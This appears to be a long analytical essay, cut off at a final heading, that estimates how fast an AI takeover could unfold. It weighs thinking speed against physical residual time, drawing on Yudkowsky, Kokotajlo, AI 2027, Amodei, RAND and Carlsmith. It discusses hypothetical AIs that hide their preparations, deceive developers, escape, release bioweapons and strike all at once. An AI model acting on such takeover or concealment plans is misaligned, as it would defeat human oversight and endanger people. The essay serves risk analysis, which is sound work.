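A commenter raised Yudkowsky's protein scenario, and Fodor replied that only a small amount of protein could arrive by post within a few days. The commenter answered that a small amount would be enough for machinery that copied itself, perhaps every 100 seconds. Growing from a millionth of a gram to a tonne takes 40 doublings, which would take 67 minutes at 100 seconds each, or 40 days at one a day. Quantity is therefore a weak objection once a self-copying machine exists, but Fodor's points about experiments and prototypes still apply to building the first one.

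In 2022 Fodor extended his criticism to Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. He noted that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and that the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. He argued that research and development requires precise equipment, particular materials, repeated testing and skills that people learn only by doing the work. He concluded that a new artificial general intelligence would need years to design and build a working nanofactory.

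A lead time is the time one organisation took, which can be much longer than the physical work requires. The fifteen years of a fighter programme include engineers' thinking, but also budget rounds, committee meetings and negotiations between governments. The table divides up the fifteen years using invented figures.

| Part of the programme | Length | Would faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
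| Design and analysis | 5 years | Yes |
| Budgets, approvals and negotiations | 4 years | Only if the AI made the decisions itself |
| Making parts, assembly and flight tests | 6 years | No |

An extremely fast AI that did only the design work would cut the programme to ten years. If it also took over the decisions, the programme would last six years, and the accelerable fraction would rise from 0.33 to 0.6. An AI could deliberate faster than a committee, but it would still have to wait for the committee if it needed permission. Finishing in a month would require a fraction of 0.994, so even with all the bureaucracy removed, the six years of physical work would have to shrink by a factor of 72.

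War gives some idea of how much organisations can hurry. *Think Twice* credits the six years of the Second World War with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before. That is probably too high, since radar and the first jet aircraft existed before the war began. The speedup also came from more money and more scientists, as well as fewer delays. Still, it suggests that much of the lead time in peacetime is not strictly necessary.

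Fodor's examples could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how long a nanofactory would take to build. An aircraft carrier takes years partly because it weighs about 100,000 tonnes, which isn't relevant to a microscopic machine. But the shipyard had already built ten carriers of the previous class, while nobody has ever built a nanofactory. The lead times are good evidence that complicated engineering involves much besides thought, but we can't use them to estimate how long an unfamiliar machine would take.

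### Speedrunners

Kokotajlo replied to Fodor a year before his exchange with titotal. He agreed that people would need many years to build nanofactories, but denied that this was strong evidence about how long a superintelligence would take. He compared a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who tries to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunners usually finish far sooner than good ordinary players, even without exploiting faults in the game, because they know exactly what to do.

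Speedrunners learn what to do by playing the same game again and again. An AI building the first machine of its kind would be more like someone attempting a speed record on a game that nobody had played. Many games also contain scenes that even the most skilled players can't skip.

Kokotajlo answered the point about lack of practice by arguing that intelligence and experience can replace each other, so a mind far above the human range might need orders of magnitude fewer experiments, at least for some technologies. Such a mind could begin with a million careful hypotheses and a series of experiments designed to choose between them as quickly as possible. He also listed several technologies that might give an AI a huge advantage, and pointed out that it would be enough for one of them to be achievable mostly by thought.

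Kokotajlo expected the step from roughly human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, and supposed that Fodor might say three to ten years, which would overlap with his own range. If people would need 60 years, as titotal guessed, five years implies an accelerable fraction of 0.92 and one day implies 0.99995. Kokotajlo's range therefore includes both futures in which governments have several years to respond and futures in which they have no time. He explains why the short end is conceivable but gives little reason to think it likely.

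### The shortest plan an AI can find

Kokotajlo replies that an AI could replace a human plan with a different one. Critics who calculate how much faster it could carry out the human plan may therefore be asking the wrong question.

Let H be the thinking that a plan requires along its critical path, measured in human time, and R its residual time. An AI with speed factor s completes the plan in R + H/s. The soonest it can reach its goal is

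the smallest value of R + H/s among all the plans it can find

As s grows, this approaches the smallest residual time R among those plans. The R of the plan that people would follow is therefore only an upper limit on that value.

Faster thinking alone can change which plan is best. In the table, plan A is the 100-day plan used to introduce the formula. Plan B replaces most of the waiting with an enormous amount of calculation and forethought.

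| Plan | Thinking | Waiting | Total at human speed | Total at s = 1,000 | Total at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 days | 10 days | 100 days | 10.1 days | 10.0 days |
| B | 10,000 days | 2 days | 10,002 days | 12 days | 3 days |

Plan B takes 27 years at human speed, so no person in a hurry would choose it. But it becomes the faster plan for an AI that thinks more than about 1,240 times as fast as a person. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI using plan B would finish 33 times as fast as people using plan A, even though faster thinking could never speed up plan A more than tenfold.

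The reply works only if the AI can find plan B and trust it. If a person could have worked out the plan in 27 years, an AI that only thought faster could too. But if the plan depends on an idea that no person would ever have, or on predictions that no person could make accurately enough to skip the tests, the AI would need to think better as well as faster. Kokotajlo assumes that it would, since he imagines a mind so capable that the gap between a genius and an average person is negligible by comparison. His reply therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Karnofsky's, in which the AIs have roughly human abilities.

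Having many technologies to choose from improves the odds of finding a quick plan, but how much depends on what the technologies have in common. If each of ten had an independent 5% chance of needing almost no experiments, the chance that at least one qualified would be 40%. If all ten depended on the same question, such as whether quick calculations can predict how molecules behave, the chance could be as low as 5%. titotal found conflicting simulations of a single nanotechnology tool, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

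A plan can also look short because the AI has misjudged it. Suppose ten plans would each take a year, and the AI's estimates vary randomly around the truth with a standard deviation of three months. On average, its lowest estimate would be a little over seven months. An AI that picked the plan with the lowest estimate and took that estimate at face value would expect to finish in about seven months but take twelve. A careful AI would allow for this error when setting its schedule, but the plan would still take a year.

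### Ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic behind Kelly's objection. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the problem to a shopping trip on which a faster ride doesn't shorten the hour spent in the shop. But they think the comparison makes the difficulty look worse than it is, because thinking can also reduce the need for experiments, and they suggest six ways it could do so.

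| Way round a slow test | When it works |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in earlier observations | The observations contain it |
| Find a quicker test that is equally reliable | Such a test exists |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests at once | The tests don't share the same errors |
| Run several complicated tests together | The AI can untangle the results |
| Build a device that does later tests faster | The device saves more time than it takes to build |
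| Build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is right | The truth is among the ten guesses |

All six are real forms of plan substitution, and human researchers use most of them. Some can be very effective. For example, if a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right 98% of the time. But repeating the test doesn't help if a contaminated sample spoils every test in the same way.

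Preparing for every outcome works best when there are few uncertainties. According to the site, the builders of the GPS satellites gave them two clocks, one of which allowed for Einstein's theory. Covering every case is easy when there is one question with two possible answers. With three questions and ten possible answers to each, there are 1,000 combinations, and a machine that works under all of them might be much harder to build.

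A faster testing device is itself an engineering project. If it takes 60 days to build and shortens each experiment from 14 days to one, it saves time only in a plan with at least five experiments in sequence. With ten, the total falls from 140 days to 70, of which 60 are spent building the device.

The site's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished early but still took thirteen years. Its planners had expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It came in $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as what happens when intelligent people keep working on whatever is holding a project up.

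The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, a speedup of only 1.15 times. That probably understates the value of the improvements, since the planners may have allowed for some of them in the original schedule. The pace of the project's last two years is better evidence. If researchers mapped at least half of the genome in that time, they could have mapped all of it in four years or less at the same pace. Laboratories can now sequence a human genome in about a day, so reading DNA does not inherently take thirteen years.

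But the researchers couldn't start with the equipment they had at the end. People had to invent it, build it and make it work reliably before they could sequence most of the genome. The example is therefore equally good evidence that a better plan can have a far shorter residual time and that reaching that plan can take years. A faster mind would have shortened the part of those years spent thinking, but the site doesn't estimate how large that part was.

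### Einstein and the falling apple

The site also argues that people sometimes insist on tests they don't need. In its account, Einstein's general theory of relativity went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. The delay did no harm, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

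The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for how far the Sun would bend starlight. That figure was half the correct value. He corrected it by reasoning, without eclipse observations, when he completed the theory in 1915. This makes the example more favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares than their own telling of it. But the evidence from Mercury was available to him only because astronomers had already spent many decades measuring the planet's position.

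Yudkowsky makes a much bolder claim about how far thought can substitute for data in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). He imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140, in which one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, by which time people have received about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later.

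From these pictures, people work out that the senders live in a world with different physics, and eventually infer its laws. They conclude that their own universe is a simulation on one of the senders' computers. They then learn how to deceive the senders, get access to their network and have their laboratories make the parts for tiny machines. This takes three days in the senders' world and half a billion years inside the simulation. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

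Even in the story, people can't work everything out by thought alone. They need very little data, but they have to wait for it. After the first picture, the whole civilisation works for years and is still left with two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture decide between them, and the third picture forces a major revision of the theory that won.

The story's ending also consists almost entirely of waiting. Half a billion years in three days gives a speed factor of about 60 billion. In the aliens' time, the century that people spend on the aliens' version of protein folding lasts a twentieth of a second, winning the aliens' trust takes half an hour, and learning how their network works takes five minutes. The remaining time, more than 71 hours, is mostly spent waiting for the laboratories, the post and three generations of machines. Yudkowsky's characters think 60,000 times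 faster than the AI in his one-week scenario but finish only about twice as soon.

In a 2023 essay on the falling apple, titotal argues that a few frames of video couldn't lead anyone to the right theory of gravity. An AI could probably work out from them that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But gravity between two apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, so the video would show them falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The correct explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture, and an AI that preferred simple theories would rank many others higher. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy metal balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

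At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations whose software included neither theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, not that the AI would believe the theory, and titotal acknowledges that the passage can be read in other ways. The difference matters for a takeover plan because an AI can skip a test only if it is confident of the result, and considering the right answer among many others doesn't make it confident.

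Titotal also grants that a real AI would have far more evidence than two pictures, because it could read Cavendish's results and everything published since. He concludes that observations have to suit the question, and that no amount of intelligence makes up for lacking the right ones. This would hardly slow an AI down on well-studied questions. It matters most for machines unlike anything people have built and measured.

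### Time that institutions add

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world will hold AI back in more ordinary ways. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk that draws on their joint work, Narayanan describes four stages: people invent a method, make products with it, start using those products and, more slowly, change how they live and work. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the others.

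Some of this time is physical and some is institutional. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to drive in real conditions before developers can learn from their failures. Cotra gives two reasons this limits speed: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. The two can reinforce each other. If a fault appears once in 100 million miles, a thousand cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year will take about a year to reveal it. Ten thousand cars would need only five weeks, but a city might refuse to admit so many before it knew they were safe.

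In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a more capable AI affects society through a long chain of causes, even if AIs learn to improve themselves. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene. They add that many limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI itself.

This argument is persuasive about AI that people choose to adopt, but less so about an AI that acts in secret, which wouldn't wait for customers or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how long a hostile superintelligence would need. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of their position, they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

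The words "should be" make the argument more useful because institutions can add residual time on purpose. If every laboratory waited a week before making an unfamiliar protein, Yudkowsky's one-week plan would take at least two weeks. But an AI looking for the quickest plan would also look for the quickest supplier, so the rule might add no time if even one laboratory ignored it.

A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND examined the physical obstacles more directly by asking whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that no such scenario was plausible, and looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause but not impossible.

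Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep going without people. The last two involve time. In one of the team's scenarios, factories must produce a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors stopping them. Vermeer notes that this is less than the world's yearly output of plastic. But people took decades to build the plastics industry, and an AI would have to build or take over something of comparable size.

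Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is right about the period after people lose the ability to resist, when an AI could spend a century on the greenhouse gases. But Vermeer's requirement that the AI stay hidden for long enough applies to the period before that, when people could still stop it, and only the length of that earlier period determines whether they have time to act.

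## Forecasts and scenarios that state how long things take

Several forecasts of what AI will do for science give both the time people would need and the time AI would take, which together imply what fraction of the work AI can speed up. These forecasts are about research progress rather than takeover. A hostile AI might need far less than a century of new science, and it would also need things that research doesn't supply, such as factories or obedient people. But the forecasts show how much of a very large project forecasters expect AI to speed up when they commit to dates.

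### A century of research in a few years

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains an AI to do scientific research and then runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. She writes that this would be enough to "pack decades of innovation into months". If that means 20 years in six months, the implied fraction of time saved is 0.975. A footnote gives a slower timetable for the most ambitious results. Cotra thinks the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation is more likely to take two to five years from the deployment of millions of copies than ten or more.

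She also gives figures that suggest a speed factor of about 100. Storing as much information as a brain holds would take about 1,000 of the best chips of 2021, and those chips could use each stored number about 100 times as often as the brain uses each connection between neurons. At s = 100, the implied fraction rises to 0.985. Compressing decades into months could also mean doing fifty years of work in three months, which would be 200 times faster. Minds that think 100 times faster could achieve that only by dividing the thinking among many copies or by doing the research differently.

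The AI copies in Cotra's story send out software, designs for chips and robots, payments, emails, and orders for chemicals and synthetic DNA. Somebody outside the data centre has to act on most of these, and she doesn't say how long that would take. She thinks companies are more likely to deploy and improve AIs over many years than to bring about such an abrupt change, but she chose the simpler story because it makes her argument about the AI's motives easier to explain.

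In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and co-author Fin Moorhouse base their argument on the number of AIs. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that once AI research effort matched human effort, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from more efficient models and 2.5 from more hardware. At that rate, two years later AIs would be doing 625 times as much research thinking as people. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, though in their abstract they write, more boldly, "over just a few years".

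These growth figures cover only thinking. No matter how much thinking AIs do, a century of progress can fit into ten years only if the rest of the critical path takes ten years or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than particle physics or drug development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The compressed history speeds up everything equally, including the construction of the plants that made the bomb's uranium. They point out that a real acceleration would leave people at their usual speed, and compare this to living through the century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

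In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts that they would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

| Forecast | Human time | Time with AI | Compression | Implied fraction |
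|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's main prediction | 50 to 100 years | 5 to 10 years | 10 | 0.9 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, "less than a decade" | 100 years | 10 years | 10 | 0.9 |
| The same authors' "few years", if that means five | 100 years | 5 years | 20 | 0.95 |
| Cotra's "decades" in "months", if that means 20 years in six months | 20 years | 6 months | 40 | 0.975 |
| A possibility that Amodei is open to | 1,000 years | 10 years | 100 | 0.99 |
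| A possibility that Amodei doubts | 100 years | 1 year | 100 | 0.99 |

These fractions assume that thinking takes no time. If AIs think at ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, a tenfold compression would require a fraction of 1 unless they divided the thinking among themselves or found better experiments, both of which he expects.

A thousand years of progress in ten and a hundred years in one are both hundredfold speedups, so they have the same implied fraction, but Amodei finds only the first conceivable. He argues that experiments and equipment have an "irreducible" delay, and that researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He suggests that developing a drug from start to finish would take about a year. Ten years would then allow ten rounds in sequence, while one year would allow only one, and nearly everything would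 have to work the first time. He can imagine a thousand years of progress in ten because the AIs could also run many projects in parallel.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world moves at its own speed, so working with cells, animals, hardware and people takes time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, habits and governments hold back many changes that would work technically. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computing requires.

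He expects some of these limits to loosen. An AI might develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help to build a larger particle accelerator. He expects such limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find ways around them gradually. This plan substitution takes years, because somebody has to develop each new method using the old, slower ones.

Amodei assumes an AI that respects the law. A hostile AI could skip clinical trials and permits, but it would still have to run the experiments it needed itself. Chaotic systems would be a particular problem for a long plan made in advance, because the AI would have to act, see what happened and adjust, and each adjustment would add a step to the critical path.

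Amodei supports his optimism about biology with the history of its major discoveries, which are usually new tools or techniques. He estimates that scientists make about one a year, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

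Those 25 years are good evidence that better thinking could have saved time, but they don't show how long the rest of the work would take. The first treatment based on CRISPR won approval in 2023, 11 years after researchers showed that they could aim CRISPR at chosen DNA. Amodei argues, however, that trials go much faster when a treatment clearly works. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in nine months, and he says two months would arguably have been enough.

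### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives dates for each stage of its AI research. In March 2027 an AI matches the best human coders, and by December the company that built it has a superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* collects the forecasters' estimates of how long each stage would take if only people worked on it and had no additional computing power. Later in the scenario, AIs convert factories to make robots, which the last row of the table compares with an American example from the Second World War.

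| Stage | Human time | Time in the scenario | Compression | Implied fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the best coder to the best AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 months | 8 | 0.88 |
| From there to an AI vastly better at AI research | 19 years | 3 months | 76 | 0.987 |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years | 1 month | 1,140 | 0.999 |
| Converting factories to make robots | 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 0.67 |

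The estimates of how long the research would take humans are rough. The 95-year figure, for example, rests on a guess about how large the remaining gap is compared with the previous one. Even if people needed only 20 years for that stage, finishing it in a month would imply a fraction of 0.996.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains why the scenario puts AI research before the automation of the economy. A shortage of computing power is the main obstacle to the research, while obstacles to automation include the time it takes to build factories. If AIs can become superintelligent by improving software, they don't have to build a factory until they are superintelligent. This order therefore keeps most of the steps with long residual times out of 2027.

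Software research still has slow steps, because testing an idea means running it on computers. In the scenario, the company runs 300,000 copies of its AI at about 50 times human speed in September 2027, but research goes only about 50 times faster because the copies don't have enough computing power for experiments. Faster thinking alone would give a 50-fold speedup only if experiments took no time, so the AIs must make up for the wait by choosing better experiments or learning more from each.

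### The dispute over Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman doubts that the AIs could make up for every slow step. AI 2027 forecasts that research will go 5 times faster with the AI coder, 25 times faster with the AI researcher and 250 times faster with the vastly better researcher. Newman points out that AI research includes inventing algorithms, collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Suppose the research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, those ten are at least 1% of the work, and AI can't speed up the whole more than 100 times.

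A commenter replied that AIs needn't be better than people at those ten activities to do them faster. The forecasters define the AI researcher as at least as good as the best human at the whole job, and the commenter assumed that it also works about 30 times faster. The ten activities would then take a thirtieth of the time, raising the limit from 100 to 3,000. The commenter gave a clearer example from mathematics, arguing that a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than people, should make progress more than 1,000 times faster because mathematics requires no experiments.

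This is a strong reply to Newman's objection as he first put it, and he largely accepted it. But he then argued that an AI able to do everything such research involves would take much longer to develop than the forecast allows. Until then, AI might remain too incompetent at some activities to be useful at any speed. If AIs chose experiments badly, for example, people would still have to choose the experiments, however many AIs there were and however fast they ran.

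The reply's mathematical example doesn't settle the question for AI research, because AI researchers have to wait for training runs, while copied mathematicians wouldn't have to wait for anything. The same commenter agreed that a shortage of computing power could matter a great deal, but thought that better judgement might make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. This estimate extrapolates from differences between people. If the best researcher at an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the average one, an AI ahead of the best by twice that gap would use it 100 times as well as the best. It isn't clear that the pattern continues so far beyond the human range, and the larger speedups in the forecast depend heavily on something like it.

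Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could instead imply a large speedup, because the steps that slow research down may be ones that people do badly. Imagine 200 tasks that can run in parallel, 199 of which take people a year each, while the last takes them a century. An AI that is half as fast as people at the 199 tasks but 100 times faster at the last would finish everything in two years instead of 100. Newman replied that AI research doesn't depend on one enormous task, and asked which task it was supposed to be.

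His answer deals with the extreme example, but the commenter has a point about the fraction of a plan that can be accelerated. A step may take a long time because people lack the skill to do it faster, or because the process itself is slow. Better thinking might save nearly all of the time on a proof that has defeated mathematicians for a century, but it may do very little to shorten a training run that occupies a data centre for two months.

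A third reply relied on plan substitution. Evolution needs millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal, but engineers built aircraft far heavier than any bird without using any of evolution's slow steps. Similarly, AIs might ignore every research method that takes months and look for ideas they can test on very small models. Newman objected that a discovery made this way might improve only some parts of a large model. His critic thought one or two large training runs might be enough to combine the discoveries. The residual time would then be short, but even a single two-month run would be too long for the scenario's last stage.

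Someone would also have to keep the machines running. Another commenter listed work that people do by hand in data centres, including laying cables, testing chips under load and replacing those that fail. The commenter said the wait for some parts is longer than the forecast's whole timeline for reaching superintelligence.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, adds one of the steps missing from their model, the time needed to retrain AIs with new algorithms. Including it made the predicted rise to superintelligence somewhat slower. One of the three forecasters also gives a 25% chance that slow steps nobody has thought of would stretch the period from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at almost everything to at least six months. Lifland, by contrast, shortens the model's estimate because AIs might also speed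 up the design and production of chips.

The update puts real-world progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 instead of March. A later start is compatible with any value of f, so the delay is little evidence of how fast events would move afterwards. The new forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any deliberate delays that governments or companies might add.

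### Two and a half years of building

AI 2027 allows more time for physical work. In the branch where the AI takes over, the superintelligence arrives in December 2027 but doesn't kill people until mid-2030. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the AI could act as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), host Daniel Filan asks why such a capable AI would wait more than two years. Lifland answers that it would have little to lose by waiting and would want to be extremely sure it could manage alone. AIs first direct people to build robots and factories, and the robots then build more factories, which make more robots. He adds that the authors didn't think much about the exact timing.

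By the end of 2028, the scenario's factories make a million robots a month. If output then doubled every six months, it would reach eight million a month by mid-2030, roughly the rate at which the world now makes cars. The building work therefore still takes a long time, even with a superintelligence in charge of it.

The historical comparison for converting factories is Willow Run, a plant that Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the plant was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government first asked for it. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. Alexander is sceptical even of this, though he defers to his co-authors' research.

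The implied fraction for this work is only 0.67, compared with 0.999 for the last stage of research. Willow Run had almost unlimited money and government support, so planners had already removed many of the usual delays. Finishing in a year would require AIs to shorten some of the construction itself, perhaps by catching mistakes earlier or converting existing plants. That seems possible, but the comparison with Willow Run offers little evidence of how much time they could save.

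The years of building give people very little protection in this scenario, because Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, before most of the building begins. By then the AI has designed a successor that serves its own goals, and people in the company and the government have come to rely on its advice. He thinks the AI might be making nearly all the company's strategic decisions within months, because it would so obviously be better at making them than people are, and after that it would have no need to hurry.

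The takeover therefore depends on how quickly people hand over authority, which happens at human speed. In the scenario, competition hurries the handover, because a company or country that refused to rely on its AIs would fall behind one that did. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, would presumably expect the handover to take years. If it took three years instead of a few months, people would have that much longer to notice the AI's real aims, even if the AI had become superintelligent in December 2027, as in the scenario.

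Lifland also explains why the AI stays with the company that made it. The leading companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI could use few of them unnoticed, and AIs still inside those companies would soon overtake it. Spreading more widely would also make it more likely to be discovered. By staying, it can use data centres and organisations that people have already built.

Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) gives its timetable in the title. As Lifland remembers it, the AI releases a biological weapon before it can survive alone, then offers vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. People would still do the physical work, but mostly after the attack, so the AI can strike earlier than in AI 2027. It would then depend on frightened survivors who know what it has done.

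### What AI has sped up so far

Within AI research, people have tried hardest to measure AI's speedup of programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times faster with AI. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about four times on average, which the forecasters suspect is too high. If AI's share of the work took no time, that share would be 0.17 for a speedup of 1.2 and 0.75 for a speedup of four.

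These fractions describe the AI of 2026, and they could rise as AI takes over more of the checking and decision-making that people still do. They would have to rise a lot to match the scenario. A programming project that would take people two years would take six months with a fourfold speedup. With a 76-fold speedup, as in the middle stage of AI 2027's research, the whole project, including the tests, would take less than ten days.

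## Which conclusions need a fraction near one

The arguments for rapid takeover reach several conclusions, and an objection can refute one without affecting the others. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that an AI might get nanotechnology in about a week, that the first AI to do so could decide everyone's future, and that people will have only one chance to build such an AI safely. These claims don't all depend on how much of a plan faster thinking can shorten, so it makes more sense to test each one separately than to accept or reject an author's whole position.

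### A ten-year plan with 100 days of waiting

Suppose a plan would take people 3,650 days, with 3,550 days of thinking and 100 days of physical steps on its critical path. The accelerable fraction is then 0.973. The table shows how many days the plan takes if the AI goes through the physical steps once, twice or ten times. The AI needs the results of each round before it can begin the next. For simplicity, extra rounds require no extra thinking.

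| Speed factor | One round | Two rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human speed) | 3,650 | 3,750 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 455 | 555 | 1,355 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 204 | 1,004 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

At 355 times human speed, the thinking takes ten days, so no further increase in speed can save more than that. Going from 1,000 times human speed to a million times saves three and a half days. A second round of physical steps adds 100 days at any thinking speed. This makes the plan less than 3% longer for people but nearly doubles the time a very fast AI needs. Once an AI thinks a few hundred times faster than people, the length of this plan depends almost entirely on the number of physical rounds.

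### Winning a conflict eventually

An AI that thought no faster than a person would finish the one-round plan in ten years. For AIs to win eventually, the plan has to be workable and has to run for those ten years without anyone stopping it. Neither condition requires that faster thinking can shorten a particular fraction of the plan, or that the rest of the plan takes little time.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, describes one way AIs could gradually become able to take over. People may need a superintelligent AI to defend them against a superintelligent hacker, another to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow, and AI-run armed forces to face other countries' AI-run armed forces. No single AI could then take over, but all of them together might be able to. Carlsmith thinks this will probably happen at some point if people keep developing and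 deploying AI unabated, though he adds that they could try to stop the AIs from coordinating. People could become this dependent over five years or over fifty, so the AIs don't need to do anything quickly, as in Karnofsky's account of prior deployment.

A takeover plan that takes longer is less likely to succeed, because people have more time to discover and stop it. A critic who shows that the physical steps take years has therefore shown that a takeover is less likely, but not that it is impossible.

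### Striking everyone at once

A simultaneous strike can follow a preparation of any length if the preparation stays hidden, as the timer in *AGI Ruin* illustrates. But AI Impacts responds to the "same second" passage in *AGI Ruin* that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too, since people run the power stations and factories it depends on. An AI that wanted to survive would first have to arrange replacements for those people. If that took three more rounds of 100 days, an AI with a speed factor of 1,000 would strike on day 404 instead of day 104, and the strike would be just as sudden.

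### Leaving people no time to respond

People can stop a plan if they discover it early enough to finish their response before the AI finishes the plan. Suppose they discover the one-round plan on day 30 and need 90 days to respond. They would finish on day 120, but the AI would finish on day 104. If the AI needed a second round, it would finish on day 204, 84 days after they did. Raising the AI's speed factor from 1,000 to a million would reduce that margin by only three and a half days.

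The time an AI spends thinking may give people no warning. Ordering equipment, hiring helpers and building things leave traces that outsiders can notice, but thinking on a computer may not. The one-round plan takes 455 days at ten times human speed and 100 days at a million times human speed. But if the slower AI did all its thinking before it ordered anything, people would have at most 100 days of visible activity in both cases, and the speed factor would make no difference to whether they could respond.

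Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move up their own troops. In May the Germans got through too quickly for that. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began. That was far from instantaneous, but it was too little time to redesign the Maginot Line, the main French fortifications, which France had started building eleven years earlier. A commenter on the essay describes this as a system going off course faster than its controller can correct it, and notes that France had misjudged both speeds.

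The same comparison applies to several AIs acting separately. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and another escaping later, without coordinating. If people need 90 days to contain an escaped AI, they can deal with the two in turn when the escapes are six months apart, but have to deal with both at once when the escapes are a few days apart.

This conclusion therefore needs a short residual time, or preparation that stays hidden until it is nearly complete. The accelerable fraction doesn't have to be near one, because a short plan can finish quickly even if most of that time is spent waiting.

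### Letting the first AI decide the outcome

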